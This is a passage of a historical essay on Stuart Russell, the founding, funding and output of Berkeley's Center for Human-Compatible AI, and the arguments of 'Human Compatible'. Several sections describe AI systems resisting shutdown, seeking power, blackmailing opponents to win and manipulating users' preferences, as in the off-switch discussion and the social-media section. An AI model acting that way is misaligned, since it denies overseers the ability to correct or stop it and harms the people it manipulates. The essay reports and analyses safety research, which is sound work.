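Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and a machine could have them too. The two call these normative assumptions and think a small set might be enough, so they see "no reason for despair". Their result rules out learning values from behaviour with no assumptions, which Russell had never proposed. He had listed people's irrationality, inconsistency and weak will as "obvious difficulties" on his undated slides, and both Berkeley games assume a person who is at least roughly rational.

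That assumption rules out the perverse coffee drinker, but it helps much less with the person who stays up too late watching television, who may simply be unable to stop. The off-switch game has the same difficulty, because its threshold of 31% depends on how often the owner is wrong. If she keeps cancelling expensive hotels, the assistant can conclude either that she often cancels by mistake or that she dislikes expensive hotels. It should start to ignore her in the first case and stop proposing expensive hotels in the second, but it cannot tell which case it is in from the cancellations alone.

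## The founding and record of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, from 2016

When the off-switch paper came out in November 2016, Russell already had a research centre in which to pursue its questions. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) launched on 29 August 2016, and the grant that paid for it has the same date, according to CHAI's *News*. The grant came from Open Philanthropy, which began as a project of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that had interviewed Russell in February 2014. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mainly advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away their fortune. Jacob Steinhardt, the graduate student who took part in the 2014 interview, is now a Berkeley professor and a CHAI affiliate.

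Russell now had a private funder and the beginnings of the technical framework he had told GiveWell the field needed. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) includes his statement that the work was "in the very early stages" and that he hoped to find good doctoral students and postdocs and start training them.

### The plan of 2016

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Russell led the centre with seven co-investigators and collaborators at three universities. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who had written the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper with him, were at Berkeley, as was Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. Griffiths was the only psychologist among them, although the theory depended on how real people make decisions.

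The proposed research had four parts. The first was learning values from several sources at once, such as text and video. The second was how to define an objective using terms that a machine can only partly observe and that people have only partly defined, such as "health" and "death". A machine can measure a pulse but cannot directly measure health, and doctors disagree about borderline cases. The third was the structure of human values, including the effects of people's limited ability to calculate and their inconsistency, as when someone stays up too late watching television. The fourth covered conceptual questions about trade-offs between people and whether values stay stable over time.

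Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant of $1.11 million a year would cover 56% to 74% of the first-year spending but only 16% of the later amount. Russell also had roughly $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, but he had already committed most of this money or soon would. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Competition for those grants was fierce, so Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the decision. The application almost certainly failed, since CHAI's later reports describe a centre that relies on donations.

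The reasons Open Philanthropy gave for the grant were mostly about building up AI safety as a field, which could happen even if assistance games failed as an approach. It expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and to let those already in the field spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the subject as part of ordinary machine learning. A study of how philanthropists had built other fields had given it the impression that successful efforts very often paid for new academic centres.

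The other reason was Russell himself. He seemed to Open Philanthropy to be more focused on the risks of advanced AI than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware", and it thought him a good communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Berkeley staff reviewed this text before publication, and funders rarely criticise the people they fund. The first claim is still easy to believe for 2016, though it reflects how few such academics there were as much as Russell's own focus. With so few others like him, the centre also depended heavily on him.

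### A forecast without a result

Open Philanthropy was experimenting with writing down the predictions behind its grants so that it could check them later. For CHAI, it recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The two years ended in August 2018, but in January 2026 the grant's page still showed the forecast without a result. Open Philanthropy may have scored it privately.

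The centre almost certainly passed, though the public record allows only a rough guess. The reputation half of the test was easy to meet because it required only one adviser's approval. By August 2018 CHAI's researchers had published at several of the main AI conferences, and Open Philanthropy later more than doubled its support.

The spending half of the forecast is more doubtful. The grant and the Leverhulme money together supplied about $1.26 million a year. Even if Russell still had all the money from the Future of Life Institute and DARPA and spread it over those two years, it would have added only $310,000 a year, for a total of $1.57 million. CHAI needed at least another $430,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy had written that it knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial sum in the near future. The forecast therefore depended partly on finding such a funder. CHAI may well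 have missed the target, depending on what other donors gave.

A score would have shown very little about Open Philanthropy's judgement anyway. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Open Philanthropy could learn something only by collecting many such forecasts and checking whether about half came true.

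### Later grants

Open Philanthropy remained the main funder whose gifts are easy to trace. Some of its money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate non-profit that hires people and buys equipment for university groups. Andrew Critch, a mathematician from MIRI, had helped launch both BERI and CHAI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The two organizations are closely linked, and BERI even employs Russell's executive assistant.

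| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | Launch, over five years | $5,555,550 |
| January 2019 | BERI | Machine-learning engineers | $250,000 |
| November 2019 | Berkeley | Students and postdocs, over two years | $200,000 |
| November 2019 | BERI | Researchers and other support, over two years | $705,000 |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | Renewal, over five years | $11,955,246 |
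| February 2022 | BERI | A computing cluster | $1,126,160 |
| By 2024 | BERI | Interns, over two years | $1,050,000 |

The smaller grants show where the centre was short of help. The first BERI grant in the table was made after professors and students persuaded the funder that CHAI would make more progress with more engineering support, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*, published by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for another year of researchers on BERI's payroll, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records the supplement for students and postdocs. Open Philanthropy wrote that the 2022 grant would also pay for a part-time system administrator to look after the new machines. The sum for interns was originally $500,000, according to Open Philanthropy. The larger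 figure, from an update in May 2025, appears in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, a copy of the funder's records.

The renewal was by far the largest grant, and Open Philanthropy intended it for more research and student training. It works out at $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual rate of the first grant. The grants in the table total $20.8 million, excluding a 2017 grant to BERI, or about $2.1 million a year over the centre's first ten years. That is far below the $7 million a year that Russell had in mind. Other donors also gave to CHAI, but nothing in the centre's reports suggests that they came close to making up the difference.

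### Staff, courses and workshops

CHAI started slowly. It held its first workshop in May 2017, took on its first assistant director, Rosie Campbell, that October, and made Critch its first research scientist in March 2018. By September 2020 it had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of five (Russell 2020, *Progress Report*). *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell 2022) repeats those numbers but also announces eight new affiliates, eight new graduate students and a new postdoc, so its headcount was already out of date.

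In the spring of 2016, before the centre began, Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI. It drew in Jaime Fisac, who became one of CHAI's better-known doctoral students. In the autumn of 2018 Critch and Russell taught a course on the safety of artificial general intelligence. In the spring of 2020 Russell, two philosophers and an economist taught a third, on making decisions on behalf of many people, a problem that the models with one person and one robot leave out. That autumn a record six new doctoral students arrived to work with Russell and Dragan. The Berkeley committee that admits AI students, which includes several CHAI investigators, had noticed more applicants naming CHAI.

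Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop, the easiest measure of its growth, rose from 30 people in 2017 to 50, then 90, then 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved the workshop online. A little over half of the 2020 participants reported that it had led them to make significant changes to their work. This is weaker evidence of the workshop's influence than it seems, because CHAI chose participants on the recommendation of earlier ones, so most were probably already sympathetic, and people tend to answer generously when a host asks whether an event was useful.

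In October 2022 the National Science Foundation paid for a separate workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI, which 51 people attended. Russell (2023) noted in *Progress Report* that it was CHAI's first government-funded workshop. It was still far from the full programme he had discussed with GiveWell in 2014, since it lasted only a weekend and was meant to draw up a research agenda.

### What the centre produced

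CHAI aimed its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences. Russell thought his new way of building machines had to become normal practice in AI, and that it would not if it stayed within what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". He thought the papers had helped make safety a respectable subject. That is plausible, but many other things in those years also helped, and the centre's own report to its supporters is not a reliable guide to how much the papers contributed.

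*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extends the early theory to situations that the designer of a reward function didn't anticipate. It treats the function as evidence of what the designer wants, and as most reliable in situations like those used in training. Suppose a designer tests a robot mower on lawns and paths, and gives it 1 point for cutting a patch of grass and 0 for crossing a patch of path. The tests include no flower beds, so the designer doesn't mention them. A robot that takes the score literally values a flower bed at 0 and drives through it whenever that is quicker. A robot using inverse reward design takes into account that it would have behaved the same way in the tests if a flower bed were worth −10, 0 or +1. If it treats these values as equally likely, their average is −3, so it will accept any detour that loses less than 3 points.

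Four other lines of work give an idea of the range:

- *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) shows that a machine can learn what people want from how they have left things. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it.
- *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works out how one machine should serve several people who disagree about the facts as well as about what they want.
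- *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) gives a mathematical version of Omohundro's argument. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best for an agent to keep its options open, and a machine that somebody has switched off has none.
- *Adversarial Policies* (2020) trains opponents that beat apparently robust game-playing agents by behaving almost at random. A 2023 sequel found a simple way to beat Go programs far stronger than any human player, using a strategy that Russell called silly and that no person would fall for.

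The Go result is CHAI's most striking demonstration, though it doesn't involve assistance games. Russell used it to argue that seeming to work is not enough and that designers need proofs. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second, because it shows that trained networks have hidden weaknesses but not that anyone can prove a large network has none.

The 2020 report claims less about the off switch than some of Russell's public statements do. It concedes, much as Carey had argued in 2017, that a machine with bad starting assumptions may still resist shutdown. It claims only that the paper had "taken a bite out of" the problem and made it easier to discuss. It also describes the whole programme as in its first phase.

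Paper counts are a poor measure of the rest of CHAI's record. CHAI reported 54 papers by its researchers for the 18 months to the end of 2021 and 32 by its students for the 12 months to April 2023, so the totals don't cover the same people. Its publication lists also include a lot of work that affiliates and co-investigators would probably have done without CHAI. For example, *SUNRISE* (2021), which Abbeel co-wrote, presents a method for improving ordinary reinforcement learning, which is part of the standard model that Russell wants to replace. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is probably the most widely used item on the lists. It introduced a test that AI companies adopted to show how capable their language models were.

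The centre also advised governments. In a May 2023 report, Russell credited his involvement with getting recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, into the "high-risk" category of the European Union's AI Act. The Act was still a draft at the time, and the EU adopted it the following year. CHAI's senior scientist Jonathan Stray co-wrote a brief on recommender systems for a US Supreme Court case, and the brief came up in oral argument.

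### Where the students went

In 2016 Russell had hoped to train people who would take the work forward, and his former students are the best evidence that the plan succeeded. CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former doctoral students among its alumni. Their latest jobs, as far as CHAI has kept them up to date, are these:

| Employer | Number | Former students |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 3 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fisac (Princeton) |
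| Independent AI safety groups | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Large AI companies | 5 | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| Other companies | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

Gleave founded FAR AI, a research organisation, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. METR tests what advanced AI models can do, and MATS trains newcomers to safety research. Scott Emmons, another of Russell's doctoral students, went to Google DeepMind, though CHAI lists him as an affiliate. Critch, who joined as a research scientist, now spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI.

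Hadfield-Menell's job came closest to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for. As far as Russell knew in 2020, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misaligned objectives and the new model. Shah came to Berkeley to work on programming languages, joined CHAI in 2017 and in April 2018 made the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research, public. By 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers, and a team of 12 had summarised almost 1,500 papers. It was probably more useful to people outside the few established groups than any single research result.

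The credit CHAI deserves varies a great deal from person to person. Sadigh began her doctorate in another professor's laboratory in 2012 and finished it in 2017, so the centre existed for only her last year. Hadfield-Menell started in 2013 and turned to safety while working with Russell, so the credit is much clearer in his case. Shah switched subjects after he became convinced that building safe AI was important, and CHAI gave him a place to work on it. Some of these people would have entered the field without the centre, but nobody knows how many.

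Dragan was one of CHAI's founding investigators, never a student there. CHAI's page still lists her only as a Berkeley professor, although she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. The page is unreliable elsewhere too, and still lists the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as about to join Princeton in July 2018.

### The centre in 2026

Russell still heads CHAI, and Mark Nitzberg is its executive director. Six of the seven original co-investigators are on its faculty list, all but Halpern, though Griffiths has moved to Princeton. Berkeley's Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, who both apply AI to health, have joined. New doctoral students arrived in the autumn of 2025, including one who works on better ways to learn human preferences. The centre's latest annual report dates from May 2023.

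CHAI planned to bring about 250 people to its tenth workshop, at Asilomar on the Californian coast from 4 to 7 June 2026, more than eight times as many as attended the first. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) invited posters on 15 topics. One topic covers both assistance games and human–AI collaboration. The others include the safety of large language models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained network), governance, and bounded rationality, which Russell studied in the 1980s.

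Of the goals in its 2016 plan, CHAI did best at training people, which its funder cared about most. Many of those people now work on AI safety in universities, companies and independent groups. Progress on the research agenda was less even. CHAI's researchers studied learning from several kinds of evidence, human inconsistency, and trade-offs between people. In 2022, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined how recommender systems change what their users want, which bears on the stability of values. None of the 14 main outputs in the 2020 report addresses the problem of objectives that depend on words like "health".

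Judging by the funding that can be traced, the centre never reached the size Russell had planned, but its finances are hard to assess from outside. The five-year grant renewal from 2021 ended around the start of 2026, unless Open Philanthropy extended it.

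## "Human Compatible" and the rewritten textbook, 2017–2021

CHAI wrote its papers for other researchers, but in 2017, the centre's first full year, Russell presented the same ideas to a general audience in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He said he was trying to redefine AI to mean building "provably beneficial machines". In 2014 and 2015 he had called for intelligence "provably aligned" with human values. He also used "provably beneficial" in the titles of his conference slides in January 2017 and an essay he published that year.

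In October 2019, on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, Russell explained why he disliked the old phrase "value alignment". It suggests that designers should work out the right objective and put it into the machine. Russell thinks they can't, partly because people don't know their own preferences. For example, he had never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he couldn't say whether he would like it. The word "beneficial" requires only that people end up better off.

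### Gorillas and King Midas

In the talk, Russell used two comparisons that he repeated for years. One, which he called the gorilla problem, was that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species a few million years ago, and gorillas now have almost no control over their own future. Taken alone, this comparison suggests only that people should stop building better machines. Russell refused to accept that conclusion, both because of the benefits of better machines and because he is an AI researcher.

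Russell (2022) later estimated the benefits of general-purpose AI in *If We Succeed* by supposing that it gave everyone on Earth the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13,500 trillion today (674/0.05). The estimate assumes that the machines can do all this, but investors need to believe only a small part of it to keep paying for research. Russell concluded that the momentum looked unstoppable, so somebody had to make the technology safe.

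The King Midas problem illustrates what would go wrong. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food, drink and family did too. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave the same warning about machines in 1960, after a draughts program learned to beat its author.

The gorilla and Midas comparisons are incomplete without each other. Gorillas never chose what humans would want, so their fate shows only that a weaker species loses control when a stronger one has its own aims. The Midas story explains why the aims we give a machine might still conflict with our own.

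### The case against the standard model

Russell says it struck him around 2013 that the field had been thinking about AI the wrong way. *Human Compatible* traces the error to a definition of intelligence. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. Machines, unlike people, have no objectives of their own, so in this "standard model" the designer has to supply them. Russell points out that other fields work the same way. Control engineers minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility or profit.

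The model works well in the laboratory because chess and route-finding come with an objective built in, and because a researcher who gets an objective wrong can reset the system, correct the objective and try again.

An objective is much harder to state outside the laboratory. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig give the example of a self-driving car that has to reach its destination safely. Every road carries some risk, so a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. The designer has to decide how much risk to accept for a faster journey, how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it must brake for its passenger, and these questions are hard to settle in advance.

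The same mistake is more harmful when machines are more capable. A chess program that could reason about the world beyond the board might try to win by blackmailing its opponent, or by bribing the audience to rustle papers while the opponent was thinking. Russell and Norvig write that such behaviour would not be "insane", because it follows from making victory the only objective. People could not count on resetting the program, since a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent interference. Russell compares the result to a chess match between humanity and the machine, which humanity would lose.

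In the laboratory, the ability to reset a system does more to limit harm than the simplicity of its objectives. Researchers have always written bad objectives, like the one for the textbook's robot vacuum cleaner, and have corrected them easily. So Russell's argument is strongest where the harm comes before anyone notices, where people can no longer do without the system, or where the machine can resist correction. It is much weaker for an ordinary commercial program that its owner can update overnight.

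### The claim about social media

Russell thinks the standard model is already doing harm through the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies designed them to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. In *Human Compatible* he says that the algorithms learned to change people's preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that this works better than showing people what they like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The consequences he lists include "the resurgence of fascism", the dissolution of the social contract beneath democracies and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

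An invented example shows when this could happen. A moderate clicks on 10% of the items an algorithm picks for him. Suppose that showing him 200 partisan items, of which he clicks on only 6%, would turn him into a partisan who clicks on 14%. Over 1,000 items, matching his current tastes gets 100 clicks, while converting him gets 124, with 12 during the conversion and 112 afterwards. An algorithm that maximises long-run clicks would therefore convert him if he will see more than 400 items. An algorithm that only picks the item he is most likely to click on next has no incentive to convert him, because as a moderate he is less likely to click on partisan items. It could still change him by accident.

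The claim therefore depends on whether the platforms' systems plan ahead, whether extreme users are easier to predict, and whether the effect is large enough to move national politics. Russell was more careful elsewhere. On the podcast he said the algorithms "seem to have figured out" how to modify people. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism, and the source he cites for the manipulation is a magazine article he wrote with Mark Nitzberg of CHAI and Olaf Groth.

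Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, later tested the claim directly. During the 2020 American election, they gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithm's selection. They reported in Science in 2023 that after three months these users had spent much less time on the platforms but were no less polarised. The experiment was short and everyone else kept the usual feed, so it can't exclude a slow effect on a whole society, but it does count against the strong version of the claim in the book. Russell's example is still sound as an account of an incentive, and as a case where a reset is difficult for commercial reasons.

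### The three principles

Viking published *Human Compatible* on 8 October 2019. Russell said on a podcast that he wanted it to "reorient the field of AI". He proposed three principles, which he meant as guidance for designers, not as rules to program into a machine.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." This rules out any purpose of the machine's own, including survival. Russell noted in 2017 that it contradicts Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot must protect its own existence.
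2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." This rules out the standard model's fixed, known objective. A machine that believes it has the complete objective never asks permission, because its plan must already be right.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." This rules out engineers installing their own idea of a good life. Behaviour here includes commands, choices, silence, and everything that people have written, filmed or built.

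The wording had changed since the 2017 talk, in which the robot simply did not know human values. The new word "initially" allows it to become certain later, the situation that worried Yudkowsky. The machine's objective now referred only to people's preferences, while the talk had also mentioned their values and objectives.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean preferences between whole futures, not passing wants. In the book he suggests that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they would rather live. A request is therefore only limited evidence of what a person prefers. Someone who stops at a petrol station in the desert, 250 miles from the nearest town, and asks a robot for coffee does not want it to return with a cup ten days later. If the station has no coffee, the robot should offer tea.

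Uncertainty alone would not make a machine defer to anyone. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to value a durian at +6 or −10. If it can't learn anything more, it can use the average, −2, and behave exactly like a standard machine with that objective, so it won't serve the fruit. If it can ask first, it serves the fruit only when the value is +6, for an average of 3. Russell therefore sees the flow of information from people while the machine is running as the main difference between the two models.

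Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, thought he had proposed similar ideas first. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compared Russell's principles with his own 2012 paper, which had won a prize from the organisation now called MIRI but had since been largely forgotten. The agent in that paper also maximises human preferences, knows nothing about them at the start and learns them from its interactions with people. Hibbard praised the book and called its agreement with him "a form of vindication".

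Hibbard's proposal does resemble Russell's, but it handles uncertainty differently. It has two stages, in which one agent learns about the world without acting in it and a second takes over only once there is a model of each person's preferences. Russell's machine acts while it is still unsure what people want, and that uncertainty makes it willing to ask and to be corrected. Hibbard also acknowledged that he had not cited the research on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell's method comes from.

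### What "provably" covers

In the TED talk, Russell said he could prove a theorem under which a person is "provably better off" with such a robot than without it. He was more exact in his 2022 essay, where he wrote that under certain assumptions about the robot's starting probabilities, its value to people is non-negative, meaning it could be zero.

In an assistance game, the person and the robot look for the pair of strategies with the highest expected value for the person. In one available pair, the robot does nothing and the person carries on as before. The best pair can't be worse than that one, so on average the robot can't leave the person worse off.

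The theorem holds only on average, so individual outcomes can still be disastrous. Suppose a robot cannot ask its owner before taking an action that has a 99% chance of gaining her 10 and a 1% chance of losing her 500. The expected value is 9.9 − 5, or 4.9, so the robot acts, and the theorem still holds if she loses 500.

The average also depends on the robot's beliefs. Suppose an action is worth +10 to half of all owners and −30 to the other half, but the robot starts out believing that only 5% of owners are in the second group. It calculates 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 and goes ahead, although the action's true average value is −10. In the book, Russell advises giving some probability, however small, to every logically possible preference. This prevents the robot from ruling out the truth, but the robot in this example already gives the second group's preference a 5% probability and still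 does harm.

A guarantee about a real machine needs several more assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The machine has a sound model of how people act | It concludes that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose |
| The machine finds the best strategy | An approximate strategy may be worse than doing nothing |
| Doing nothing is harmless | People who have come to depend on the machine suffer when it stops |
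| The game includes every relevant action and outcome | The machine does damage that its calculation leaves out |
| The software carries out the design | A programming error cancels the proof |

Carey's 2017 sign error is a case of the last kind. Large neural networks make the problem harder because engineers train them rather than writing out their reasoning, so nobody can easily check what such a network is uncertain about. In a 2022 essay, Russell predicted that within a decade the field would swing back towards modular systems built on logic and probability, which would suit proofs much better. He acknowledged that far from everyone shared this view.

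He also accepts that a correct proof would not be enough. Someone who wanted to take over the world could remove the safeguards and run an unsafe system, and he has little hope of preventing this, given the world's record with malicious software. People might also hand over so much of the running of civilisation to machines that they forgot how to do it themselves. A well-designed machine might refuse to help with that, but people could build one that was more willing.

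### Reviews and doubts about superintelligence

Newspaper reviewers mostly liked *Human Compatible*. The Guardian called it the most important book on AI that year, while the reviewer for The Times found its technical parts too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued it partly as "crystallized proof" that top scientists now took AI safety seriously.

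David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote a more hostile review in Nature. He praised Russell's treatment of present-day misuse of AI, but complained that Russell neglected its present benefits, gave an inconsistent account of intelligence and failed to convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He also thought the machines in Russell's examples showed little intelligence, such as one that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly.

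By Leslie's definition, an intelligent being would see that the plan is monstrous. Russell defines intelligence as skill at reaching an objective, whatever it is, so a machine he would call intelligent could know that people would be horrified and carry on. Choosing between these definitions doesn't settle whether anyone will build a machine that skilled and that indifferent.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Portland State University, took up that question in a New York Times article, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell, 2019). She argued that human intelligence is an integrated whole whose emotions, biases and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives by living in human society rather than have them inserted, and common sense and social judgement would temper them.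 She objected in particular to Russell's example of a climate system that restores carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels by reducing the human population to zero.

She also doubted that a thinking machine would keep a computer's advantages. She borrowed an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who pointed out in 1979 that neurons do complex calculations, yet people can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking program might likewise be unable to use its hardware's fast arithmetic. This is a good argument against assuming that a program that can think will also calculate quickly, but the program could use a calculator, as people do.

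Mitchell thought general intelligence was inseparable from human limitations, though she wrote, "I can't prove it." If she is right, Russell's problem mostly goes away, but his case for research requires only a fair chance that she is wrong. In 2022 he asked what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain. He also agreed that intelligence is not a single scale. A search engine remembers well but can't plan, while a chess program plans well but can't remember, so he didn't expect machines to overtake people at a single moment. He thus conceded something to both critics, but he thought that machines able to do everything people do would already be far ahead in many areas because of their speed and memory.

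Others hoped to avoid the danger by building only specialised tools. Russell answered on the podcast that narrow projects produce general methods. Yann LeCun's work on reading the handwriting on cheques led to the convolutional networks that later transformed image and speech recognition. Many tools also have to be agents, since a robot can't look after a dog without perceiving and acting.

### Objections to serving preferences

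Armstrong and Mindermann had shown in 2017 that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want. Russell replied with the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could logically have wanted to lose every game but been so irrational that he kept playing winning moves. Russell objected that this interpretation makes the word "preference" meaningless. He proposed assuming "minimal rationality", meaning that when a choice is obvious, people generally make it. If someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, a machine may conclude that they prefer the money.

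This works well for easy choices, from which a machine could reason towards harder ones, but less well for weakness of will. Going to bed is the obvious choice at two in the morning, yet people still watch another episode. Russell listed weak will among the ways behaviour misleads, but minimal rationality does not explain how a machine would recognise it.

Russell wants machines to respect everyone's preferences, and in his talk he joked about how hard this would be. A digital assistant that serves only its owner delays the UN secretary-general's plane so that the owner won't miss his anniversary dinner. A robot that serves everybody refuses to cook its owner's dinner because people in South Sudan need help more. Russell said economists and philosophers understood such trade-offs, and he invited them to help. His 2022 essay still listed whose preferences machines should serve as an open question,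 along with how to compare the strength of two people's preferences.

Hibbard had proposed an answer in 2012. He put everyone's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, then applied a function that rises more and more slowly, so that helping dissatisfied people counts for more. With a square root, for example, raising one person from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.131, while raising another from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.051. But the common scale gives a person who hardly cares about the outcome as much weight as one who cares desperately. Hibbard called his solution "a hack" and saw no good theoretical alternative.

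Russell points out that a machine that learns from bad behaviour need not copy it. If a passport official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, the robot can help with the school fees. This works when people do harm as a means to something else, but not when they enjoy it. If a million people each gain 0.001 from watching someone's humiliation and the victim loses 500, adding up the gains and losses favours the humiliation by 500. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Russell cites on the subject, argued for leaving out sadism, envy and malice altogether. A designer who does so has made a moral judgement that the machine could not have learned from behaviour. This is in tension with Russell's third principle, that human behaviour is the machine's ultimate source of information about human preferences.

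In *Human Compatible*, Russell warns that a machine built to satisfy preferences could change them into ones that are easier to satisfy, as he says recommendation algorithms do. Most people do not want a machine to remake their preferences, and serving the ones they have now would guard against that. But a machine that served a six-year-old's preferences for life would do her great harm, because a child's preferences have to change. In 2022 Russell asked whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and he gave no answer.

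One can also object that satisfying people's preferences is not the same as doing them good. Russell's idea on the Paris métro had been about the quality of human experience. In his TED talk, he answered that he did not mean "touchy-feely, goody-goody values", only what people would prefer their lives to be like. Because these preferences cover whole lives, a person raiding the fridge at midnight can be acting against them even while eating. This answer is weaker for someone whose considered preferences come from oppression. Russell himself wrote that propaganda can mould what people want to suit those in power, and a machine that served the resulting preferences would satisfy all three principles.

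### A new definition in the textbook

Pearson published the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* in April 2020, with a copyright date of 2021. In the preface, Russell and Norvig say they previously defined the goal of AI as creating systems that try to maximise expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. In this edition, they "no longer assume that the objective is fixed and known". The system may be uncertain about what people want, and has to learn what to maximise.

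The fourth edition's first chapter has a new section called "Beneficial machines", which describes the standard model as "probably not the right model in the long run". The third edition had mostly reported what Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others thought about the dangers. In the fourth, Russell and Norvig make the argument themselves and put the gorillas and King Midas in the introduction, which nearly every student reads. By 2017 more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries were using the book. Norvig's name on the new definition also matters because he had not spent the previous years campaigning for it.

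The rest of the book changed much less. Although the introduction calls the standard model inadequate, Russell and Norvig acknowledge that almost all the book's technical material still belongs to it, because almost all research does. Parts of a few chapters cover the new approach, discussing the off switch, assistance games, inverse reinforcement learning and the inconsistency of human preferences.

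The introduction also simplifies one of the new results, stating that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about the human objective. This leaves out the condition that the person decides well. It also overlooks machines like the hotel assistant, which was unsure how good a booking was but sure that it was good, and so had no reason to wait for its owner.

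In *TI pioneer*, a 2026 interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, the interviewer asked Russell whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into the textbook's foundations in, say, 2010. Russell added that it could have been 1994. He still thought that organising the field around the agent had been very useful. But in the first edition he had failed to notice the standard model itself, the assumption that an agent must maximise some measure of performance. That assumption covered all the research of the time, from route-finding to robots frying eggs, but it fails in the real world because nobody can fit everything that matters into one measure.

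Russell remarked that the first edition already contained an example of the problem, the robot vacuum cleaner. He and Norvig had also ended that edition by asking what would happen if the field succeeded, so he does not seem to have overlooked the danger of AI. But for almost twenty years he did not connect that question to the example near the front of the book.

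## How AI researchers received his argument, and what his standing added

The textbook put Russell's argument in front of students, few of whom had settled views on it. Working researchers were a harder audience, and there is unusually good evidence of what they thought because AI Impacts put the argument to them directly in a series of surveys. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, answered.

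### The question and the answers

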